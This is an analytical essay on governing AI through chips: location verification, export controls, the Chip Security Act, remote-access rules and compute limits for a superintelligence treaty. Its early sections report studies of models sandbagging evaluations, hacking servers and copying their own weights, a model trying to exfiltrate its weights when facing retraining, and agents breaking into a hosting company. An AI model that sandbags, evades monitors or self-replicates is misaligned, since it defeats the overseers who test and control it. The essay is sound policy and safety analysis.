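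A chip could also block the release of a model that had not passed a test for deception, or for a dangerous ability such as copying itself. Aarne and Petrie write that a chip could apply such a test alone only if the test were fully automatic and robust against cheating. Cheating by the model itself is the hardest kind to deal with. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes experiments on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. Some models can sandbag when told to, subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests for models that reasoned openly about sandbagging without being told to, and found none. In a few cases, however, models noticed the test and changed their behaviour. The search would also have missed any model that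 sandbagged without stating its reasoning.

Hardware might be more useful after a developer has found the problem, which requires studying the model. A developer that catches its model gaming its training may want to warn its competitors, but they could suspect a trick to slow them down. Signed records from the chips could make the warning credible.

The abstraction argument is strongest here, because every available substitute for assurance about the model's goals relies on tests the model may be able to fool.

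### A model that copies itself

A model that escapes from its developer needs new hardware to run on, so access to chips could be an obstacle. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations, tests four abilities the model would need: obtaining its weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on the new machines, and keeping control of them without being shut down.

Early in 2023, the best model succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models were succeeding in more than 60 per cent. They were best at obtaining computing power and worst at installing themselves and staying in place. In one task, the model had to get past an identity check by forging a photograph and an identity card, and all the models in AISI's original study failed. Such checks are a simple way to control access to chips, though AISI expected models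 to improve at forgery.

RepliBench tests the abilities separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested most of them in sequence. A model was instructed to break into a server, find its login details, copy over a set of weights and start a working copy there. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with public weights that runs on a single Nvidia A100 chip, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33 per cent. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which ran on two H100 chips, refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 19 per cent of the rest.

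Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The researchers gave both models the weights of the larger Qwen model to install instead of their own, which are on servers Anthropic controls. The experiment did not test whether an AI could steal a leading model's weights from its developer.

In one run, the copies continued the chain without help. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, breaking in through a different weakness each time. The researchers stopped the run after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

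The experiment leaves out some of the hardest steps. The instructions named the target, and the targets had suitable chips. Each server had one easy weakness and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection, and it stored login details in places where real servers rarely keep them. Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck is finding reachable, badly protected servers with suitable chips on the real internet. They also did not test whether the copies could survive attempts to remove them.

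In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how an attack could spread across a whole network. Their program used a model with public weights to plan its attacks and reached most of the machines in an isolated network of 33, in which the researchers had planted common weaknesses. Ordinary machines could carry the attack further, but only by sending queries to captured machines with chips able to run the model. The attack therefore still depended on finding suitable chips, although it did not need many.

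None of this shows that a model would try to escape unprompted. AISI warns that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did try under special conditions. For example, when researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests, it tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another such test, in which an automatic process repeatedly shuts down an agent's services and researchers observe whether the agent copies itself in response.

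If every data-centre chip refused to run weights without approval, an escaping model could copy itself to a captured server but could not run there. This would matter most for the largest models, which need data-centre chips and so would have few other places to run, and much less for a model such as Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough for the best consumer graphics cards. A large model might also train a smaller successor to take its place, as Air and colleagues point out, although the successor would presumably be less capable.

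Without such a lock, people would have to notice the copies and remove them. An escape produces signs such as large file transfers and unusual activity on chips, but so does ordinary AI work. Each copy in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas companies in a 2024 survey cited by Air and colleagues took a median of ten days to detect an intruder.

### How little hardware could be enough

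All chip controls depend on the assumption that a dangerous system needs chips that somebody can control. The forum post *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* challenges this assumption. According to the post, its author and the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky have all estimated that a high-end personal computer, or something weaker, is probably enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at intellectual work in general.

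Estimates this low usually start from the human brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not inherently require a data centre. If the brain's way of learning can be written as a fairly simple program, a modern graphics card may already do as much useful arithmetic per second as a brain. On this view, today's models need so many chips because their methods are inefficient.

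Recent progress supports at least the direction of the argument. AISI finds that the cost of developing an AI system of a given capability has fallen quickly. In Air and colleagues' experiment, a model running on one chip did as well on one task as GPT-5.4, a leading model that OpenAI released in March 2026. A result on a single task is only weak evidence of where the minimum for human-level AI lies.

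The main objection is that the brain shows what is possible but not how to do it. Nobody has written the program, and scientists do not know how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the useful part of what a brain does. Plausible estimates differ by factors of thousands. Even if a low estimate for running AGI were correct, the amount of hardware needed to create it would still be unknown.

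The difference between running and creating is large for current models. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 27 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight and token, this takes

6 × 2.7 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training the model on a single chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 130 years, while ten thousand such chips would need five days. A limit on large clusters could therefore have prevented the model's creation, even though the finished model runs on one chip. Once the weights were public, the limit could not stop people from running it. The calculation would no longer apply if somebody found a training method that learns as efficiently as a child does.

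Aarne and Petrie make a different objection. They argue that better algorithms also help developers with the most chips, so the largest projects should remain ahead and could use their stronger AI to defend everyone else. Governments would then need to control only the most advanced current models and could allow older capabilities to spread. This is plausible for computer attacks, where a stronger model can find and repair a weakness before a weaker one exploits it. It is less reassuring for a pandemic virus, because a defender with a better model still has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and an older model capable of helping someone kill billions of people would still be dangerous.

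AISI calls the time before dangerous capabilities become cheap an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. Controls on chips could lengthen this buffer, which may otherwise be short. In 2025, AISI estimated that the best closed models were four to eight months ahead of the best open ones.

The forum post also argues that a limit on hardware could permit a ruthless AGI and rule out an ethical one, because an AGI that cares about others needs extra computation to work out whom its actions would hurt. This would happen if the limit fell between the minimum amounts of hardware that the two need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, suggests restricting hardware that can perform 15,840 trillion operations per second or more, roughly the rated speed of sixteen leading data-centre chips. A commenter on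 the post replied that almost no randomly created superintelligence would be ethical, so a limit high enough to permit one would be fatal anyway. The post's author answered that if the chance of surviving were, say, 10 per cent, the higher limit would still be better. The commenter's position seems stronger, since nobody knows how to make AGI ethical on any amount of hardware, and the author concedes that nobody knows where either minimum lies.

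If the low estimates are right, chip controls could at best delay a disaster. No government could inspect every personal computer, and the computers people already own have no such controls.

### Who holds the keys

To seize power with AI, a small group would need enough chips to run many copies of its models. It might well own them legally, as a government or a leading company would, and in that case selling chips only to approved customers would not stop it.

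Aarne and Petrie write that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country. Hardware could in principle guarantee that a drone obeys the lawful chain of command, or that it requires a person's approval before it attacks. Aarne and Petrie consider this speculative. Engineers would have to translate these requirements into rules that a chip can check, and then stop an army from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war begins. A chip may not even be able to detect that it is steering a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

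Splitting control of the chips looks more promising. A flexHEG could accept new rules only if several states had signed them, and could always permit some basic uses, such as computation on small clusters, even if a majority wanted to forbid them. No single government could then exempt its own chips from the rules or shut down everyone else's.

But the same locks could help a would-be dictator. Governments could abuse the power to switch off other people's chips, and a state that secretly broke the locks could gain even more. It could refuse to sign any change to the rules and remain the only state not bound by them. In this scenario, unlike the others, a badly designed hardware control could provide a step that the scenario would otherwise lack.

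### Scenarios that run into each other

The chokepoint view is strongest for unauthorised training and international races, because both take many chips and someone other than the user could refuse to supply the chips or check what they do. The abstraction argument is strongest when a lawful developer loses control of its AI. This division is roughly right for each scenario on its own, but it becomes less clear when one scenario causes another.

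A lawful developer might release a model too early, and one reason is that it is racing its rivals. If they could all use their chips to prove that they had paused, the developer could test its model for another year. The hardware would then lower the risk of losing control of the model without detecting anything about the model itself. The size of the reduction would depend on what researchers did in that year. If they still had no test for hidden goals, the developer could lose control later even if everyone had fully complied with the pause.

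Hardware could also help after people lose control of a model. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that block the transfer of a model's weights to unapproved machines. A misaligned model confined in this way would at least be in a known place, where people could switch it off. But it might not need to leave, because a model can do damage over the internet from wherever it is running. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

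A limit on training takes effect earlier than any of this, and it applies equally to careful developers, criminals and hostile states. But it works only if it is low enough to rule out dangerous models, and only while training those models still requires large runs.

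## Controlling who holds the chips

Keeping chips away from a dangerous customer requires knowing where the chips are, being able to withhold them and noticing when they go missing. The chokepoint view holds that this is feasible for chips and much harder for AI's other inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes a detailed case for this view. Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, also insists that no chip function separates good AI from bad AI. The two positions are compatible because the paper is mainly about who can build and run powerful models, not what those models will do.

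### Four properties of computing power

AI developers need data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues focus on computing power partly because AI progress has depended heavily on it. The amount used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers had to make up the difference by using far more chips. The paper also gives four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than the other inputs.

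Large amounts of computing hardware are detectable. Amazon's cloud company announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which come in units of eight that draw 10.2 kilowatts each. The chips alone therefore need 20,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 = 25,500 kilowatts, as much as a town, and the building also needs cooling, permits and a grid connection. Datasets and algorithms give off no such signs. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, claims that developers cannot acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, noting that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that most data centres also do ordinary computing, so a satellite picture of one does not show that it trains AI.

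Chips are also excludable, meaning their holder can stop others from using them. Anyone who wants to run a computation must own or rent a chip, and the holder can always unplug it. While one customer uses a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Information is harder to control. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each is a 54-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and the original owner still has the file after a thief copies it. Algorithms are even harder to contain. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

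Computing power can be measured too. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Nobody can measure talent this way. Citation counts are a rough indicator, but they favour older researchers and vary between fields.

Finally, very few companies can make the chips. In 2024, Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly replace a supplier that refuses to sell.

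Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that comes out at the end, as follows.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

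The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. The trained model scores high on concentration because few organisations can produce a leading one, but this helps little once somebody has published or stolen the weights. Criminals or hostile states could then run a copy in secret. If the model designs a dangerous virus, the design can spread without any chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that regulating the use of finished models is not enough, and that governments also have to act earlier, while a developer still needs a large cluster.

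They do not claim that the approach covers everything. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and acknowledge that a specialised model could be dangerous even if it took little computation to train.

### Is AI separate from other computing?

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, thinks this whole approach rests on a mistake. Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that "AI" is not a useful name for something governments could regulate, and that what people call AI is a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. He adds in *It's Just Distributed Computing* that primitive forms of AI go back to the 1950s, and that large machine-learning applications have been part of this system since the rise of the internet, raising the same worries as today. If he is right, nobody can draw a clear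 line between governing AI and governing computing in general. Mueller concludes that many proposals are either infeasible or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree, which could backfire on their proponents.

Defenders of the chokepoint view can reply that they only need to define a kind of chip, which is easier than defining AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* puts the relevant share at about one in 400,000 chips produced. American export rules already identify such chips by their technical performance and do not cover the ones in phones, laptops and washing machines. A weather service that buys the same chips for its forecasts would also have to follow the rules, which would be inconvenient for it but would not make the rules unworkable.

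The reply works for very large training runs but weakens as the dangerous system gets smaller. If a few ordinary graphics cards were enough to build one, a government would have to supervise computing in general, as Mueller fears. New training methods could also weaken the reply. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe algorithms that need much less communication between chips, so a developer no longer has to keep all the chips in one place. They expect training to become harder to detect and shut down, both when it is distributed across several clusters and when it is decentralised across computers contributed by a community of volunteers.

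Training on volunteers' hardware would weaken the chokepoint view more than training across several data centres. A company that trains across five data centres still has to buy or rent data-centre chips, and a register of chips would include them even if no single building looked suspicious. Volunteers may use hardware they already own, which no register covers. The reply about chip types does not answer Mueller's warning about centralised power, because defining precisely which chips to control does not settle who should control them.

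### Export controls and smuggling

The United States already uses its position in the chip supply chain to impose export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies these controls to AI chips, mainly to limit what China can do with AI. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, but not its more powerful Blackwell chips.

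Smugglers evade the controls by routing chips through other countries. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia, for example, imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. The shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

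Nobody knows the total value of the chips diverted to China. The Transformer article cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, C4ADS, a non-profit research group, identified only $13.4 million worth of certain Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. The group also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to one Singapore company, which is under investigation for diverting chips and denies wrongdoing.

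These figures measure different things. The $13.4 million covers only chips whose movements the investigators could trace, while the $4.6 billion is what one company bought, wherever the hardware ended up. Nvidia says the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. But even the $1 billion reported by the *Financial Times* would matter for AI training. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, it would buy about 33,000 chips, more than Amazon's cluster of 20,000. The diverted chips presumably went to many buyers, so this does not mean that anybody secretly assembled such a cluster. Lawfare's claim is still too strong, since people have acquired large numbers of advanced chips without the seller or the government stopping them.

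### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification is meant to expose this kind of smuggling by checking that chips are not in China. The leading method, which times a chip's reply to a message, has five steps.

1. A trusted organisation sets up a landmark server, a computer whose own location it has confirmed.
2. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
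3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The server stops the clock and checks that the right chip signed the right number.
5. It converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random because otherwise a smuggler could record the chip's answers in advance and have an ordinary computer in Malaysia play them back. A relay in Malaysia would also fail. It doesn't have the secret key, so it would have to forward the number to the real chip in China, and the server would measure the extra delay.

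The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the delay. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in the glass of an optical fibre. For a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds, this gives

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres in a vacuum, or

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres through fibre.

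Most internet traffic over such distances goes through fibre, so 1,000 kilometres is the realistic figure. But someone trying to cheat could use a radio link for part of the route, and radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a verifier who expects an adversary should use 1,500 kilometres.

Ordinary delays can only make the chip look further away than it is. Cables take detours, routers hold up the message, and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip is at the end of a 450-kilometre cable. The signal's round trip through the fibre takes 4.5 milliseconds, and if the routers and the signing add another 5.5, the server can establish only that the chip is within 1,000 or 1,500 kilometres.

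Whether that is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Kuala Lumpur is the island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds cannot be there. Bangkok is just over 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 5.5 milliseconds to rule out China. Using more servers narrows down the location, because the chip has to lie inside all of their circles.

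Satellite navigation would be more precise than the timing method, but its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake. The timing method also reveals only a chip's rough location and none of its data, which is an advantage for customers who worry about surveillance.

A fast, correctly signed reply is strong evidence that the chip was inside the circle at that moment, or at least that its secret key was, since somebody could have extracted the key and put it into another device. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is. The chip could be in China, but it could also be broken, in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. The check gives inspectors a list of chips to look for, but they still have to find out what happened to each one.

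The method looks cheap. Engineers have demonstrated it on H100 chips, using servers rented from Google. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year ($2.5 million to $12.5 million in total), plus a firmware update costing less than $1 million. James Petrie, one of the researchers behind flexHEGs, points out that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key.

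### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. Since then, its deadline has become longer and its text less specific. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also have required the government to study two more ambitious ideas, checking what the chips compute and changing how illegally acquired chips work. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that August kept the location verification requirement but extended the deadline to a year.

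On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga filed a version for the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year, under the title U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among

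- regular audits or stocktaking at the customer's site,
- regular statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for,
- timed replies to a landmark server, and
- any other method that gives significant confidence.

A chip can therefore meet the requirement without any new function, as long as someone counts it in person. The June text no longer mentions the two ambitious studies and does not direct the department to require an off-switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip outside a permitted area) or any physical change to the hardware. It covers only data-centre chips and exempts all chips in the United States.

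Rehman (2026) criticises the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman has no legal training, but the main criticism doesn't require any. If inspections come at regular intervals, the owner can prepare for them, for example by moving incriminating equipment elsewhere. For this reason, nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Timed replies have an advantage over inspections because a server can send challenges at random times at almost no cost.

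The committee's bill, in the passage Rehman quotes, also required the final regulations to make companies tell the government when a check failed to confirm a chip's location. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text from June, the regulations "may" include such a duty. This change matters more than the choice of technology, because if nobody has to report failed checks, the government may never learn that chips are missing.

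In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The demonstration on H100 chips is better evidence, though it does not show how well the method would withstand owners who try to defeat it.

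The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the options in September 2026. Infobae, which also draws on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that CSET found timed replies to be the cheapest option, and that they are the hardest to evade. The cost finding is plausible, since audits require sending people to every site repeatedly. If timed replies are both the cheapest option and the hardest to evade, there is little reason to let exporters choose another, except for chips that cannot reply.

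Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

Even then, the act would only help the government find chips, and would not give anyone the power to disable a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to confirm it has a valid licence before operating.

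### Nvidia's own tracking

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, for customers who want to monitor their chips across several data centres. The customer installs a program on its servers, which sends readings such as power use, temperature and utilisation to a service that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware reports that the system estimates location from these readings and from network delays. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that the program can only observe. To avoid fears of a hidden off-switch, Nvidia gave it no means of disabling a chip.

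At first, Nvidia let customers choose whether to use the tool. Jacobs points out that this made it nearly useless against smuggling, because a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia then began to require it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these providers will use it to prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery, and said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

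That is a large number, but it covers chips whose owners have agreed to be monitored, rather than chips at risk of smuggling. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained exactly how the audits will establish location.

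According to TecnoAndroid, the tool supports three generations of chips but provides attestation only for the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, an auditor gets readings from software on the customer's own server, without a signature from the chip to confirm them. A dishonest customer might alter that software. This gap matters because dealers in Shenzhen have openly sold H100s.

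### Renting instead of smuggling

A company in China can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, sending its data over the internet and downloading the trained model's weights. Every chip in that data centre would still pass a location check. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI development already took place on rented chips.

For years, American export controls did not clearly cover selling remote access to computing power. BIS had advised that this was a service, not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS (2026) changed this by announcing a new rule on 15 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides access to more than a certain amount of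 computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another country on a restricted list. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre, if it starts renting them to such a company.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,840 (990 × 16). The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750.

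Suppose a customer stays just below the limit by renting 750 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, for a total of 3 × 10^17 per second. The chips would need more than a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But they would need only about two months for the 1.6 × 10^24 or so FLOP it takes to train a model with 27 billion weights, the size of one that copied itself between servers in the experiment by Air and colleagues. The rule would therefore hold back the largest projects but allow training runs that could produce a worrying model.

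Kryś and colleagues warn that a customer might also split the work between several cloud companies, a practice they call compute structuring. The rule counts linked data centres that share work as one, but each company sees only its own part of the work and may not know about the others. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a provision against another form of evasion, which also requires a licence when a foreign intermediary trains a model on rented chips and passes it on to a restricted company.

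The rule relies on the cloud company, rather than the chip, to find out who its customers are and who owns them, and to keep records. That makes it easier to introduce than a new hardware mechanism, but it works only as well as the company's checks. It may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Standard lists that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, among the proposals still before Congress when Nvidia made its announcement.

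### From smuggling to extinction

Controls on who holds chips could block some of the routes to disaster, but preventing smuggling is far from enough to prevent extinction. Policymakers wrote these rules mostly with China's armed forces and American industry in mind.

These checks are most useful against an unauthorised group that wants to train its own powerful model, because each shipment of chips is another chance to catch it. Suppose the group orders 10,000 chips in ten monthly batches, and the seller checks each batch a month after delivery. When the first batch does not respond, the seller can refuse to send the rest, leaving the group with one or two thousand chips. If all 10,000 arrive in a single shipment, the check comes too late to keep any from the group. The threat of losing future deliveries also doesn't deter a shell company that never planned to order again. The bill would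 not disable any chips, so those already delivered would keep working.

Even the smallest smuggled shipments could supply enough chips for a group that has stolen a finished model, and the group could probably rent that many without crossing any threshold. Location checks and the remote-access rule do almost nothing to stop such a group.

Export controls may help the leading state in an AI race stay ahead, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on how it uses its lead. It could take the time to test its models properly, or keep going at full speed for fear that the controls will fail. Knowing where chips are would be more clearly useful for an international agreement, because no state can verify a limit on computing without knowing what chips the other side has. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register of AI chips, and Rehman wants the American government to keep records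 that could later be used for a treaty. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows such records but does not require them. It would also leave out every chip in the United States, and China would hardly accept an agreement that counted only chips elsewhere.

Location control does not help when a lawful developer loses control of its own model, because the chips are where they should be. The bill does not cover chips that an American developer keeps in the United States. A model that escaped onto other companies' servers would not trigger an alarm either, because those chips would also be where their owners had registered them.

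## Limiting how much computation goes into training

Unlike a location check, a limit on training compute also restricts developers whose chips are in permitted locations. It is the most direct answer to the abstraction argument because, if dangerous models require very large training runs, banning those runs prevents the models from being built, and nobody has to examine their goals.

To limit training computation, regulators need a way to measure how much each training run uses and a limit low enough to exclude dangerous models. They also have to keep the limit effective as developers learn to get more out of each operation. Hardware can help a lot with measurement but hardly at all with keeping the limit effective, which is the hardest of the three.

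### Counting operations on a chip

On-chip metering means that a chip, or a device attached to it, counts the operations the chip performs. Ansari compares three designs.

The cheapest design would adapt the performance counters that Nvidia already builds into the H100, adding logic to compare their count with a maximum set by a licence. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against an owner who wants to cheat.

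James Petrie has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works, and it accepts a new allowance only with a valid digital signature. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Defeating one block would achieve little because there are so many, but all of them lie exposed on the chip's surface.

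In a flexHEG, the meter would be part of the enclosed processor, which monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip. Engineers can protect one enclosure more thoroughly than thousands of blocks, but anyone who breaks into it defeats the whole meter. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties between rivals. None of these meters was ready when Ansari wrote in April 2026, and a review he cites found no working prototypes.

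### Adding up a training run

One chip's meter shows only that chip's share of the work. If all the chips work equally fast, the total for a run is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it takes three days.

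Real training runs are harder to meter because several customers may use the same chip in a month, and a developer may train a model in stages on different machines. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP in one data centre, then moves the weights to another and uses the same amount there. Neither site's meters reach 10^24 FLOP, but the model's training has used 1.2 × 10^24. To detect this, a record of the computation already used must accompany the weights, in a form the developer cannot forge. According to Ansari, flexHEGs could keep such a record without counting the same work twice.

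A limit on training computation also needs a rule for which computation counts toward a given model. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a very broad rule that counts every computation whose result could have changed the model's output, going back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. The total therefore includes data preparation, any later fine-tuning, and the training of other models that supplied training data, but not trial versions that the developers looked at and discarded.

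No meter could apply Aguirre's rule by itself, because the chip that trains a model has no information about whether people or another model wrote the training texts. An auditor would have to trace where the data came from as well as add up the meters' counts of computation.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a global limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from advancing towards superintelligence until it is safe to build, which could take decades. The draft sorts training runs by size.

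| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits all code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors approve the run on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The treaty would count operations as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher figure, so developers could not make a training run look smaller by changing the number format.

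The main limit is lower than the amount of computation several developers had already used for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be fatal. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas the size of a run is known in advance.

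The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The coalition could not take back the released weights, but it could try to stop people from improving those models substantially.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely if necessary. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using fast 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the lower speed used above, 4 × 10^14 operations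 per second per chip, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take five years.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to locate sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. By these estimates, searches could miss sites near the treaty's limit of 16 chips, so the treaty would depend on sales records and informants at that scale.

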